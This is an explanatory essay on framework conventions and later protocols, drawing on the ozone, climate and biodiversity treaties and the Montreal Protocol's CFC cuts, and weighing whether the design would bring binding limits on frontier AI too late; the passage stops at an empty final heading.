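# Framework conventions with later protocols as a staged design for AI governance

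## What is a framework convention, and how do its protocols bind states?

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims, general duties and common institutions, and leave specific obligations to later treaties, usually called protocols. States used this form for the ozone layer, the climate and biological diversity, and in 2026 Singapore's foreign minister asked the United Nations to explore it for safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of how such a treaty might work for AI, describe the design as a two-step process. Because specific obligations come second, the design raises the question of whether binding limits would come too late for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

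A binding limit is a treaty obligation specific enough to tell whether a state has broken it, such as a percentage cut, a cap or a ban. General duties are also legally binding, but a government that has promised "appropriate measures" can defend almost any conduct as appropriate. How long states take to move from general duties to binding limits depends largely on politics, but part of the delay is legal, because a protocol is a separate treaty that states must negotiate, adopt and ratify.

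### The steps of treaty-making

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and they consent in steps that can be years apart. Ivers's *From issue identification to entry into force* describes the usual sequence for environmental treaties. Scientists, campaigners or a government draw attention to a problem, and an international organisation convenes experts to establish the facts. Governments then give a committee a mandate to negotiate a treaty on a stated subject. The committee negotiates the text, usually over a few years, though the law of the sea took twenty by Ivers's count.

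When the negotiating states adopt a treaty, they agree on its text but are not yet bound by it. A state that signs the treaty expresses an intention to join. It should not undermine the treaty's objectives in the meantime, but it has no duty yet to carry them out. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which for most governments requires the approval of a parliament or some other domestic procedure. Even then, the treaty usually needs a set number of ratifications before it enters into force and becomes binding. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it. Bodies such as the European Union can also become parties if the treaty allows it.

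The biodiversity convention went from the first expert meeting to entry into force in about five years, according to dates from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2011). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a first group of experts in November 1988, and in May 1989 a second group began to prepare a legal text. This group had become the negotiating committee by February 1991. States adopted the convention on 22 May 1992, it had 168 signatures a year later, and it entered into force on 29 December 1993, ninety days after the thirtieth ratification. The pace was partly due to a deadline, the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Ivers reports that the head of UNEP, worried that the text would not be ready, replaced the committee's chair and in effect put his own draft before the delegates. Yet the conference of the parties (COP), the regular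 meeting at which parties review a convention and can adopt protocols to it, did not meet until 28 November 1994, two and a half years after adoption.

Negotiators choose how many ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. The Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), an unofficial text of the ozone convention, requires twenty for the convention and eleven for any later protocol, unless the protocol provides otherwise. The climate convention needed fifty. Despite its lower threshold, the ozone convention took three and a half years from adoption to entry into force, while the climate convention took less than two. States adopted the climate convention in May 1992 and it entered into force on 21 March 1994, according to a note in the United Nations Treaty Series. In these two cases, governments' eagerness to ratify seems to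 have mattered more than the number of ratifications required.

### Definition and origin

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the general rules on treaties. It has no separate rules for framework conventions because, as Villalobos and Maas point out, states established the technique only some years later. The definitions therefore come from scholars. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, finds no fixed model but several common characteristics. The framework sets out the regime's objectives, the parties' broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leaves more detailed rules and specific targets to other agreements, which states may conclude in parallel with the framework or after it.

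Villalobos and Maas define framework conventions as generally multilateral, law-making treaties under which "initially underspecified obligations and implementation mechanisms are subsequently specified via protocols". "Law-making" here means that each party must fulfil its obligations regardless of what the other parties do. The alternative is a stand-alone treaty, which contains its specific obligations from the start.

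The two accounts differ slightly on timing. For Villalobos and Maas, the specific rules come after the convention, though they favour a hybrid convention that would contain binding limits on the points already agreed. In Matz-Lück's account, states can adopt a protocol on the same day as the convention, so a long gap between the stages is common but not required. Matz-Lück also warns that framework conventions and protocols are subject to the ordinary law of treaties and are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements.

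The framework convention grew out of regional treaties of the 1970s on seas and air pollution. Gehring's *International Environmental Regimes* lists the regimes for the Mediterranean, the Baltic and long-range air pollution in Europe among the examples of a fast-growing body of environmental law. The Mediterranean states adopted a convention in 1976 together with two protocols, while the Baltic states had put much of the detail of their 1974 convention into annexes. The 1979 air pollution convention set no emission cuts, and the parties added them later by protocol. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, a report for the Institut de droit international, a society of international lawyers, traces the conference of the parties (COP) to the environmental treaties that states made after the Stockholm conference of 1972. The conferences under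 the slightly older Ramsar convention on wetlands were at first only advisory.

### The three kinds of clause

Framework conventions normally contain clauses on aims, general duties and institutions. The aims tend to be ambitious and to lack numbers. Article 2 of the climate convention (United Nations, 1992) sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, but gives no figure for that level. The biodiversity convention aims to conserve biological diversity, use its components sustainably, and share the benefits from genetic resources fairly.

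The general duties come with qualifications. Parties to the ozone convention must cooperate in research and adopt appropriate measures to control harmful activities, but only "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". The duty to control activities also applies only if they are found to cause harm or to be likely to cause it. An annex to the convention lists the chlorofluorocarbons CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114 among the substances thought able to modify the ozone layer, yet no article limits their production or use. The biodiversity convention usually qualifies its duties, such as the duty to set up protected areas, with the phrase "as far as possible and as appropriate".

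Duties to report are often much firmer than duties to act. Developed countries that joined the climate convention had to submit their first report within six months of its entry into force for them, including a national inventory of emissions and a detailed description of their policies. Anyone can check whether a government has met such a deadline. Other parties can learn from the report what a state emits, but the duty to report does not limit those emissions.

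The clauses that create institutions make the second stage possible. All three conventions create a COP, which must meet within a year of entry into force, and a secretariat to prepare its meetings and handle its papers. The climate convention also has a standing body for scientific advice, another for implementation, and a mechanism to finance developing countries. The COP may set up further bodies it considers necessary. Fitzmaurice describes the COP as the supreme organ of treaties of this type, which includes all the parties and meets every year or every second year.

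### Joining and leaving a protocol

Ratifying a framework convention does not commit a state to any of its protocols. Article 13 of the ozone convention requires separate ratification, or an equivalent act of consent, for the convention and each protocol. A state can therefore join the convention, support the adoption of a protocol, and then decline to ratify it. It remains bound by the convention's general duties but not by the protocol. Only the protocol's parties can take decisions about it, though under the biodiversity convention, a convention party outside the protocol may attend their meetings as an observer.

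A state cannot become a party to a protocol under the ozone or biodiversity convention unless it is already a party to the convention or joins it at the same time. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on Matz-Lück, report that most protocols have this restriction. The reason is that a protocol is seldom complete by itself. The ozone convention supplies its protocols with a secretariat, a procedure for amendments, rules for settling disputes and a depositary to receive ratifications, so a state that joined only the protocol would be relying on arrangements it had never accepted. Some framework conventions, however, have "implementation agreements" that are open to states outside the convention.

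Protocols differ in how far they share their parent convention's institutions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that contains the actual cuts, hold their own meeting alongside the convention's COP. The plenary body of the 1979 air pollution convention also governs its protocols. Fitzmaurice groups the 2015 Paris Agreement with these cases. The climate convention's COP serves as the meeting of the agreement's parties, and states that have joined only the convention sit as observers. The Paris Agreement is thus a second-stage instrument, although it is not called a protocol. The name has no legal effect, because under the 1969 law-of-treaties convention a written international agreement between states is a treaty whatever its designation. The aim in Article 2 of the climate convention also extends to "any related legal instruments" that the COP may adopt.

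The rules for leaving are asymmetric, like those for joining. A party to the ozone convention may give notice of withdrawal once the convention has been in force for it for four years, and the withdrawal takes effect one year later. That single notice also withdraws the state from every protocol to which it is a party. The climate and biodiversity conventions likewise treat withdrawal from the convention as withdrawal from its protocols. A state that objects only to one protocol's limits can leave that protocol, normally after the same four years, while staying in the convention and keeping its seat at the COP.

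### Amendments, annexes and COP decisions

Parties can also develop a regime in other ways, some much quicker than a protocol. An amendment changes the text of an existing treaty. Under the ozone convention, parties must first seek consensus on an amendment, meaning that no state formally objects. If that fails, they may adopt it by a three-fourths vote. The amendment enters into force once three-fourths of all parties have ratified it, but only among those that have, so a state that does nothing is not bound, as with a protocol.

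Unlike a protocol, a new annex can bind a state that does nothing. An annex is an integral part of its treaty, and under the ozone convention a new one takes effect for every party that does not object within six months. Under the biodiversity convention, the period is a year. No parliament has to act, which makes annexes attractive for a subject that changes quickly. But both conventions restrict their annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters (and, for biodiversity, procedural ones), so the main limits do not belong in an annex to either convention.

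A COP decision is a resolution of the meeting and needs no ratification. The treaty determines whether it binds states. Fitzmaurice finds that the powers of COPs differ widely and are growing. She illustrates their limits with the 2003 tobacco control convention, whose COP may take the decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation", if need be by a three-fourths majority. The legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski, whose reading Fitzmaurice endorses, argues that such general words cannot give the COP power to make binding rules, since outvoted states would have obligations they never consented to. By contrast, Article 2.9 of the Montreal Protocol expressly provides for decisions that impose binding obligations, and states accept that power when they ratify.

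A non-binding decision can still affect what a state has to do by settling the meaning of an unclear obligation. A protocol to the 1979 air pollution convention required parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the flow of sulphur across their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. It was unclear whether emissions could rise again afterwards, and the parties' plenary body adopted a "common understanding" that the lower level had to last. According to a study that Fitzmaurice cites, this reading and a similar one of the protocol on nitrogen oxides had serious consequences when the regime assessed whether certain states were complying. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, concluded in 2018 that a COP decision can count as an agreement among the parties on what their treaty means if it expresses agreement in substance.

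Fitzmaurice concedes that interpretation and amendment are sometimes almost impossible to tell apart. Still, the sulphur decision worked because the protocol already contained a percentage and a date. A COP would find it very hard to derive a number from only a duty to take appropriate measures, and a state that disliked the number could fairly reply that it had never agreed to one.

### What the first stage fixes and what it leaves open

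A framework convention postpones the hard obligations, but some of its provisions are very difficult to change once states have accepted them, which is usually called entrenchment. Negotiators who treat the first stage as a harmless preliminary may settle more than they intended.

A framework convention sets the aims of its later protocols. The climate convention expressly applies its objective to any related instrument that its Conference of the Parties (COP) adopts. A framework convention may also sort states into categories. The climate convention lists developed countries and some others in Annex I, with extra duties to limit emissions, and the richest of them in Annex II, with a duty to provide finance. The COP may revise these lists only with the approval of the country concerned. A country outside Annex I can volunteer for the extra duties, but the other parties cannot move it there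 against its will, however much its economy or emissions have grown.

Voting rules are less conspicuous but may matter more. In all three conventions, the COP adopts its rules of procedure by consensus. The ozone and biodiversity conventions allow a majority vote on amendments when consensus fails, but their articles on adopting protocols do not. The majority needed to adopt a protocol therefore depends on the rules of procedure, which any one party can block. A state that expects to dislike future limits has good reason to fight over the voting rule early, while it still looks like a technical matter.

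The institutions are entrenched in the same sense, because the parties can abolish or rebuild the COP, the secretariat and any standing bodies named in the text only by amendment, with all the ratifications that requires.

A framework convention leaves undecided almost everything that would make a limit binding, including the numbers, the dates, the activities covered and the consequences of a breach. It also leaves open which states will join each protocol, since each state decides for itself. The ozone convention obliges parties to cooperate on agreed measures "with a view to the adoption of protocols", but sets no deadline for adopting one. States concluded its Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the convention took effect and before its COP had ever met.

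A framework convention also does not guarantee that any protocol will follow. The biodiversity convention went further than most by naming a subject for one, the safe transfer, handling and use of living organisms modified by biotechnology. But the relevant article only requires parties to "consider the need for and modalities of" such a protocol, so parties that considered it carefully and decided against one would still have complied.

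## Why settle general terms before specific limits?

A framework convention may never lead to a protocol, so states that want binding limits need a reason to start with general terms. The usual reason is that governments can agree on general terms early, and that doing so makes specific limits easier to reach later. Critics seldom dispute that general terms are easier to agree on, but they doubt that limits follow. Some think a vague treaty makes limits less likely because it relieves the pressure to act.

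### Agreeing on the problem before the solution

The World Health Organization (WHO) closely examined the case for staging while preparing its tobacco convention. The international lawyer Daniel Bodansky wrote a paper on the method for the WHO in 1999, and its *Bulletin* published articles on the subject in 2000. One of these, *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, names flexibility as an important advantage. Negotiators do not have to resolve every issue in one document, and the premise is that dividing the obligations into smaller pieces advances the overall goal. In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Taylor and Bettcher describe the approach as incremental but legally binding. A government that objects to a particular tax or advertising rule can still accept a duty to work with others against smoking.

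Negotiators also tolerate gaps more easily if they expect to return to them. Spector, Sjostedt and Zartman, in *Negotiating International Regimes*, a study of the 1992 Earth Summit, observe that vague or partial agreements are acceptable in such talks because further negotiations are "already programmed". A delegation that fails to get its figure into the convention can argue for it again in those later negotiations.

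The same vagueness suits a delegation that never wants a figure. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) argues that negotiators often make a treaty ambiguous on purpose, to gain political credit for an agreement they could not otherwise have reached. Downs, a political scientist, predicts that states that wrote a vague clause because they could not agree on a precise one will run into the same disagreement in the next round of talks. If the ambiguity were accidental, they would be eager to clear it up once it caused trouble, and would usually do so without much difficulty.

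In *Environmental Diplomacy*, Susskind, a scholar of negotiation, rejects the WHO article's premise, writing in 1993 that breaking the problem into smaller, more manageable pieces will not help. He thinks only a comprehensive global approach will work, and he lists "fundamental flaws" in the convention and protocol method. He also criticizes environmental treaty-making as a whole. DiMento (2003) reports in *International Environmental Law* that Susskind finds the rules sketchy and much of the negotiation ad hoc, with no central authority to manage the process or compel states to comply.

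Dividing a problem by subject can make bargains harder to reach. A state that would accept a limit in return for money or technology can't make that trade if each matter has its own protocol. But large packages can also cause problems. Ruth Greenspan Bell, writing on the climate talks in The Environmental Forum's *Getting to Results* (2014), asks whether joining so many issues together has made it harder to resolve any one of them. Dividing the subject therefore seems unwise when one group of states will act on one part only if another group acts on a different part, but sensible otherwise.

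### Learning and trust between the stages

Villalobos and Maas, following Matz-Lück, expect a delayed second stage to allow protocols that are better informed by science and politically more robust. In the meantime, expert bodies can narrow the range of plausible harm, and national reports show who is causing it.

Downs doubts that a state must belong to a regime to learn from it. Campaign groups and the mass media spread scientific findings to members and non-members alike, and he knows of no evidence that non-members hold back because they are less well informed. This seems right about general science, but less so about information on what particular governments do. A national emissions inventory may exist only because a treaty required it, and a percentage cut is hard to negotiate without one.

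The argument about trust comes from game theory, in particular the Prisoners' Dilemma. In this game, every state does better if all cooperate than if none does, but each does better still by cheating while the others comply, so each has reason to cheat if they play only once. If they expect to meet repeatedly, they can answer cheating by withdrawing their own cooperation, and for a state that cares enough about the future, that loss outweighs the gain from cheating. John Setear's *An Iterative Perspective on Treaties* (1996) applies this theory of repeated dealings to treaty law. Staging appears to fit the theory well, since a framework convention turns one large bargain into a series of meetings, reports and smaller bargains in which states can test each other with less at stake.

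Such a test is informative only if the states had some temptation to fail it. Downs points out that many early agreements involve coordination, where no party gains by breaking the rules once they are in place. He mentions the young regional bodies ASEAN and APEC, whose first agreements were often little more than statements of principle or new forums for negotiation. A government that attends meetings and files reports on time has not shown that it will close a profitable industry. In Downs's example, it takes a larger penalty to deter a violation that would save a state twenty million dollars in pollution control than one that would save it two million.

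States may also join for reasons unrelated to the problem. Greenspan Bell cites Robert Darst's study of the Soviet Union in the 1979 air pollution convention. Darst found that formal agreement won the Soviets goodwill for other purposes, while they did little to carry out their commitments. Their membership therefore did not show that they were willing to cut emissions.

### What a standing forum saves

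The case for settling institutions first is easier to support. In 1996, when states were preparing what became the Kyoto Protocol, a UNFCCC document on possible legal forms cited a "principle of institutional economy". The convention's secretariat, subsidiary bodies and system of national reports could all serve a protocol, and its conference of the parties might also serve as the protocol's meeting of the parties. States negotiating a stand-alone treaty would have to agree on each of these from scratch.

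Parties can also use a forum to add detail without a new treaty, as those to the sulphur protocol did. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers?*, finds that the conferences of the parties to the wetlands and endangered species conventions, among others, have built systems for reporting or for monitoring compliance by decision alone. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of 647 environmental treaties, cites recent research showing that parties are more likely to amend a treaty that has a collective body and an amendment procedure. It describes these features as enabling change more than causing it, which seems fair, since parties that have a forum may still not want to use it.

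Timothy Meyer's *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (2014) adds a political argument, which Villalobos and Maas adopt. A powerful state usually prefers to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue, which lets it leave out those likely to be awkward. By joining a framework convention, it assures the other parties of a place in future negotiations, and the assurance is credible because the state gives up part of this freedom. A weaker state that fears others will write the rules without it therefore has a reason to join before it knows what the rules will be.

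An assured seat can delay limits, because under a consensus rule the state that holds it can block them. The commitment is not absolute, because states can still negotiate elsewhere. Downs's example is the land mine treaty of 1997, which more than a hundred states were ready to sign although Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq had refused to take part. The willing states could have kept talking until the others changed their minds, but Downs infers that they thought further delay would do too much harm.

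### Waiting until the right rule is known

The argument for delay with new technologies usually starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and users depend on it and change has become slow and expensive. Villalobos and Maas apply the dilemma to AI, where both the capabilities of future systems and the best responses to them are uncertain. They argue that a detailed treaty concluded in a hurry might fix the wrong rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend, while a framework convention would let governments choose the specific rules later.

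The argument for waiting depends on whether the harm done in the meantime is less than the expected harm of choosing now. Suppose that states must choose between two rules, each equally likely to be right. The right rule would prevent all harm, while being stuck with the wrong one would do 100 units of harm over the life of the treaty, so the expected harm of choosing now is 50 units. Suppose also that the unregulated problem does 10 units of harm a year. If research will identify the right rule in three years, waiting does 30 units of harm and is the better choice. If research will take six years, waiting does 60 units, and choosing now is better.

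Waiting is also less valuable if a mistake is easy to correct. If a wrong rule caused a loss of only 20, because the parties could soon replace it, the expected loss from guessing would drop to 10, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the answer came within a year. Villalobos and Maas give the difficulty of amendment as a reason to postpone specific rules, but it is equally a reason to write specific rules with a quicker amendment procedure.

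The example also understates the harm from delay, because it assumes that the harm is the same every year. In Collingridge's account, control becomes harder as the technology spreads, so each year of waiting brings more knowledge but makes control more difficult. Villalobos and Maas concede this point for AI, and doubt whether states can safely begin with broad duties if the harms may be more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change.

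### Breadth against depth

A numerical example illustrates the objection that the least willing states will set the pace. Ten states with equal emissions are negotiating a common percentage cut. One would accept no cut, another at most 10%, another at most 20%, and so on up to a state that would accept at most 90%. Each will join unless the treaty requires more than its maximum.

If all ten must agree, the common cut is zero, so the treaty includes all ten but has no depth. If a willing subgroup may go ahead alone, the result depends on how much the treaty requires of its members.

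| Common cut | States willing to join | Fall in the ten states' total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 30% | 7 | 21% |
| 50% | 5 | 25% |
| 70% | 3 | 21% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% |

The best common cut is 50%, with five members, which reduces total emissions by a quarter. Too many members leave if the required cut is larger, and those who stay do too little if it is smaller.

Supporters of staging can fairly object that this comparison covers only one moment, and that they expect reluctant states to change. Suppose every state becomes willing to cut ten percentage points more after each round of talks. The broad treaty of ten states reaches a cut of 10% after one round and 20% after two. The group of five keeps its 50% cut and gains one member a round, so total emissions fall by 30% and then by 35%. The broad treaty catches up only in the fifth round, when both have ten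 members and a cut of 50%. But if the outsiders resent a treaty they had no part in writing and stay away, the small group's cut in total emissions remains at 25%, and the broad treaty overtakes it in the third round. Downs likewise argues that the smaller treaty may be better if it gains members faster than the broad one gains depth.

The example leaves out two drawbacks of small groups. States outside the group enjoy cleaner air without paying for it, which weakens their reason to join, and polluting firms may move to them. Downs accepts that a small treaty is worth having only if its members gain substantially from it without the rest. He thinks the land mine treaty passed this test because many signatories in Asia and Africa had mines on their own soil. A ban on anti-missile research among developing states would fail it. Greenspan Bell quotes advice from George Shultz, American secretary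 of state when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, to work out an agreement with the key countries and then enlarge it. This assumes that a few countries account for most of the problem and are willing to join.

A framework convention can avoid the choice by letting all ten states join while the five willing ones conclude a protocol that commits only themselves to a 50% cut. But if protocols must be adopted by consensus, the state that wants no cut can block the other nine from adopting one, even though it would never have had to ratify it.

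Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off arises only if every member must accept the same obligation. If each of the ten states commits to its own cut, all of them can join and total emissions fall by 45%, nearly twice what the best common cut achieves. Thompson and Verdier similarly argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms is wasteful because compliance costs differ between states. Tailoring the terms through bilateral agreements avoids this waste but requires much more negotiation, since ten states would need 45 agreements to cover every pair. Castro (2014) likewise treats different duties for different countries as the kind of flexibility that theorists expect to deepen cooperation.

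Gilligan's solution is correct for the example, but in practice other states don't know how large a cut a government would accept. A government that would accept 60% has good reason to say 30% if it thinks the others will go ahead regardless. If each state enters the cut it would have made anyway, the treaty has ten members and a respectable average but has changed nothing. Different obligations remove the conflict between breadth and depth only if something else, such as money, trade or pressure from other parties, induces states to offer more than they would alone.

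### Stalemate and empty institutions

According to Villalobos and Maas, Matz-Lück sees the need for a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate. She argues that states resort to the form because they cannot agree on specifics, so negotiating any protocol with specific and enforceable duties will also be long and difficult. A slow second stage might therefore result from the disagreement that led states to choose a framework, rather than from the choice itself. Mitchell's *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* makes the more general point that comparisons of treaties have to account for differences between the problems they address.

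Some stalemates come from uncertainty about the harm or the cost of preventing it, and research or a cheap substitute can end them. Others come from an entrenched conflict of interest, as when one state's main export is the thing that others want to limit. A first stage devoted to research and reporting could do much to reduce the uncertainty, but it seems unlikely to resolve that kind of conflict.

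Governments may even create an institution to avoid acting. Radoslav Dimitrov argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that states sometimes set up bodies designed to achieve nothing, which let them present a failed negotiation as progress and deflect demands for real policy. David Victor, whom Greenspan Bell quotes, had already written that the history of environmental diplomacy shows states adopting "symbolic or opaque commitments without the intention to implement them fully". DiMento cites the lawyer David Freestone's warning that treaties nobody implements may be "worse than worthless" if they give the impression that all is well.

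A treaty made in good faith can also produce cooperation without solving the problem it addresses. DiMento reports that Gabriella Kütting considers the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme for cooperation against pollution of that sea, a success if its aim was cooperation. But she adds that cooperation without implementation does not improve the state of the sea.

Villalobos and Maas reply that some agreement is arguably better than none if the alternative is to leave large areas unregulated. General duties usually set a minimum and no maximum, so ambitious governments can pass stricter laws at home, and COPs can gradually fill the gaps. They admit that other governments may do only the minimum and put off urgent action. Whether an empty institution does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If governments were not going to agree to limits anyway, little is lost beyond the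 cost of the meetings. But a treaty could be very harmful if public pressure was about to force a government to accept limits and the treaty let it claim the problem was under control.

### Do shallow regimes deepen?

Downs, with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, empirically tested the central claim for staging, that taking part in a regime changes what states want. On this view, which they called transformationalist, governments that deliberate together and receive new information come to prefer ever more cooperation. Its advocates therefore recommend nearly universal membership, soft initial commitments with few if any targets or timetables, near-unanimous decisions, and negotiation instead of sanctions when a state falls short. A framework convention with weak duties and a consensus rule closely matches these recommendations.

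The sample was fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a UNEP register, all in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had every feature on the transformationalist list when they were signed. Seven were what Downs calls sequential agreements, which began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later. The researchers scored each agreement's depth of cooperation by how far members' behaviour had changed between the signing and recent published accounts of the agreement's effects.

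The median sequential agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements (about four of the fourteen) appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained significant after the researchers controlled for size, which matters because small groups of similar states can agree on more. Strict terms did not keep other states away for good, as the sequential agreements increased their membership by an average of 308%. At that rate, an agreement that began with six members would have ended with about 24.

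Downs also disputes the mechanism. He thinks states change their preferences mostly when prices change, often because of new technology. For example, the commission that regulates pollution of the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies developed water-based ones. He adds that deliberation by itself often achieves nothing, and cites the long talks over Cyprus and between the two Koreas.

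These results count against the hope that a soft start will deepen by itself, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Downs calls the depth scale crude and the data "a small first step". The sample has only twenty-one agreements and leaves out treaties that never entered into force, including any strict ones that attracted too few members. The measure uses conditions at signing as its baseline, so it attributes every later change in behaviour to the treaty, including changes caused by the falling prices that Downs considers so important. Mitchell's caution that states may choose soft and inclusive treaties for the harder problems also applies.

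The comparison also does not isolate the effect of staging, because the two groups differ in membership, initial duties and enforcement. A framework convention can have protocols with sanctions. Across all fifty agreements, the correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74, so enforcement may explain much of the gap. Bodansky, in Opinio Juris' *International Environmental Law as a 30% Solution* (2010), regards management and enforcement as ideal types that most regimes mix, and warns against using a single design for every problem.

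Later work finds more variation in how treaties develop. According to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, environmental cooperation commonly starts with a modest agreement that leads to more ambitious rules. Parties to the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species have amended it or its appendices 22 times. But states have never amended the 1950 convention on the protection of birds or the 1973 agreement on polar bears. Among the 647 treaties, those that restrict trade tended to have more amendments and attract more new members.

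The study proposes two reasons for this. Restrictions create firms that profit from them and lobby for more, and firms shut out in other countries press their own governments to join. For instance, when members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports from vessels registered elsewhere, Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that reformed their fisheries practices and joined. The study's finding is a correlation and concerns amendments and membership, not the state of the environment, but it fits Downs's view that incentives move states more than discussion does. A duty to take appropriate measures doesn't give firms a reason to lobby for stricter ones.

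## Why did binding cuts follow the ozone convention so quickly?

Supporters of staging rely above all on the ozone regime, where a first stage with only general duties led quickly to binding limits. The limits applied to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. When CFCs reach the upper atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. States adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985 without limiting any substance. On 16 September 1987, just under thirty months later, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, only about three months after the convention itself, which entered into force on 22 September 1988 according to the United Nations' *Vienna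 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1988).

### Why the convention contained no cuts

The negotiators had not planned to leave limits for later. UNEP's governing council started work on a framework convention in May 1981, and a working group of experts first met in January 1982. By October 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed an annex with controls on CFCs. By January 1985 the group had drafted almost all of a protocol but could not agree on its central article. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) prints two rival versions of that article.

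Six countries known as the Toronto group, among them Canada and the United States, wanted each party to choose one of four controls. A party could cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 80% within four years, ban all such use except what it considered essential, cut spray use by 70% while freezing its capacity to produce CFCs, or cut its total CFC use by 20%. The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, proposed that every party freeze its production capacity and cut spray use to 30% below the 1976 level.

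Each bloc had proposed something close to its existing policy. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the EEC already had a cap on capacity. The American expert objected that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The EEC's expert replied that the Toronto proposal was essentially a short-term ban on sprays and ignored the long-term problem. Figures from Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, gave some support to both objections. Production of the two main CFCs in 1983 was 21% below its 1974 peak, so a freeze on capacity probably left a lot of room for growth. But use outside sprays had risen by 56% since 1976, and a ban on sprays would not have affected it.

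The evidence of harm was still thin, and Tolba told the group that measurements had not yet shown a significant loss of ozone from human activity. The European chemical manufacturers presented calculations in which the threat was distant even if CFC use grew significantly. The American expert cited other models, in which ozone declined slowly at first, then rapidly once chlorine reached a critical level. If those models were right, governments that waited for certainty would act too late. The group sent both versions of the article to Vienna, and the conference adopted neither.

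### A target date for the protocol

UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) records that the conference passed a resolution on a CFC protocol the same day it adopted the convention. The resolution asked Tolba to convene a new working group without waiting for the convention to enter into force, and authorised him to call a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". It urged states to control their emissions as far as practicable in the meantime.

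The resolution was not binding, and some governments were reluctant. Japan declared that even the decision to continue work on a protocol should await the results of UNEP's scientific committee. It added that each country should decide for itself how to control its emissions.

The conference had also requested a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. UNEP held it in two parts, first reviewing the production, use and existing regulation of CFCs and then comparing ways to control them. Formal negotiations opened in December 1986. The third session met in Geneva from 27 to 30 April 1987, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). States adopted the protocol in September. These negotiations took about nine months, but governments had been discussing CFC controls for almost four years, since the Nordic proposal.

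### What states accepted at Montreal

The protocol limited each party's total consumption and let governments decide which uses to cut, so the blocs no longer had to agree about sprays. It also covered halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, which neither version of the 1985 draft had included. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the original schedule:

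| Substances | From | Maximum yearly consumption, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115 | July 1989 | 100% |
| The same CFCs | July 1993 | 80% |
| The same CFCs | July 1998 | 50% |
| Halons 1211, 1301 and 2402 | January 1992 | 100% |

Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 had a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 counted as 800. The limit applied to the weighted total for the five CFCs, so a party could make its cuts wherever they were cheapest. Production had similar limits, but a party could exceed them by 10% or 15% of its 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries.

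The final cut to 50% would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents therefore had to win a vote to stop the cut, whereas under the convention alone, supporters of a limit had to win agreement to it.

Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as their annual consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. The parties also promised to help them obtain substitutes, though the original text did not create a fund for this.

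To enter into force on 1 January 1989, the protocol needed the convention to be in force and at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The consumption threshold meant that small consumers could not bring the protocol into force alone, and that no large consumer had to make cuts while most of the others were not bound by the protocol. The United States ratified in April 1988 and Japan in September. The EEC and seven of its members, including Britain, West Germany and Italy, ratified on 16 December.

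The trade restrictions targeted states that did not join the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the protocol could not export these substances to non-parties. Other parties could, but these exports now counted towards their own consumption limits. The parties also had to list products containing the substances, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the import bans if it had submitted its data and the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and the trade rules.

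### Tightening and recovery

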